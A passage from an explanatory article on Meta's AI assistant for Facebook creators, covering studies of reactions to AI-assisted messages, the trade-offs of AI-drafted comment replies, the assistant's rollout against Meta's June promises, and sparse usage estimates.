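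People do react when they suspect or know that AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy question by text message. Some could send short replies that AI suggested. People who actually used more of these suggestions came across as more cooperative, but people whose partners suspected them of using AI came across as less cooperative.

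People can also react badly when they know for certain that AI helped write a message. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine getting a supportive message from a close friend. Those who learned that the friend had used AI to revise the message thought the friend had made less effort and were less satisfied with the friendship. Help from another person caused a similar reaction, so participants seem to have objected mainly to the friend's lack of effort.

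None of these experiments involved creators and their followers. Fans of someone with two million followers may already assume an employee answers the comments, and they expect less than a close friend would. A creator with 3,000 followers who has always answered personally has more to lose. Still, the studies suggest that unlabeled AI replies work well until people find out, which gives creators a reason not to disclose them and makes discovery more damaging.

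### The argument that drafting leaves time for real contact

Meta argues that the feature saves time "while remaining authentic and deepening the connections" on which a creator's income depends. Social Media Today warned that simulated engagement could feel disingenuous and might hurt a creator's results.

Whether AI-drafted replies help followers depends largely on how many comments the mechanic would have answered without them. If she gets 100 comments and would normally answer ten, most of the drafted replies go to people who would otherwise get no reply. A follower who asks which oil to use is better off with a correct answer approved by the mechanic than with none. But if she would have answered all 100 herself, her followers lose real contact with her.

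The less carefully she checks the drafts, the more time she saves. Suppose writing a reply takes 45 seconds and checking a draft takes 15. If she accepts every draft, 40 replies take 10 minutes instead of 30. If she rejects half of them and writes those replies herself, they take 25 minutes.

She could spend the extra 20 minutes answering a few followers at length, as some creators surely will, or making another Reel, which the app's list of priorities may encourage. Meta has published no figures on what creators do with the time. It could find out fairly easily by giving drafted replies to one random group of creators but not another, then counting how many long answers each group writes itself.

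The tool also selects comments for the creator to answer, and Meta hasn't explained how. Questions that many people ask are obvious candidates. A longtime follower's first comment might matter more to the creator, but she may never see it if she works only from the tool's list.

### How far Meta kept its June promises

At the launch, Meta promised features "that go beyond insights to help you take action" over the following months. The November update largely fulfilled this within five months. As well as explanations of their statistics, creators can now get a plan to film from, a critique of a draft and messages to send.

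The assistant still takes little action. Meta has not described it as publishing, scheduling or editing a creator's videos. This limits the harm from its mistakes, since a bad storyboard only wastes a creator's time, while an assistant with permission to post could embarrass her in front of her audience.

In June, Meta said that more creators and regions would get access to the assistant "over the coming weeks". As of December 2026, its release is confirmed only in the United States, Canada and India, and it is unclear whether Meta has added other countries. The Creator Studio app had an even narrower release in August, which excluded India and all Android users. Most Indian smartphone users have Android, so an iPhone app would have reached few creators there anyway.

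Meta has not said how many creators use the assistant, either. The only number available for the app is a rough estimate from AppGoblin's *Facebook Creator Studio*, a page from an app-tracking service, which put it at about 1,300 installations and 886 monthly users in late August, a few weeks after its release. The page also counted 26 ratings, averaging 4.36 stars. The installation estimate is about 50 times the number of ratings and may simply have been calculated from it, so the true figure could be many times higher. The estimate also leaves out everyone who uses the assistant through the dashboard inside Facebook, where Meta launched it and where most creators would first come across it.
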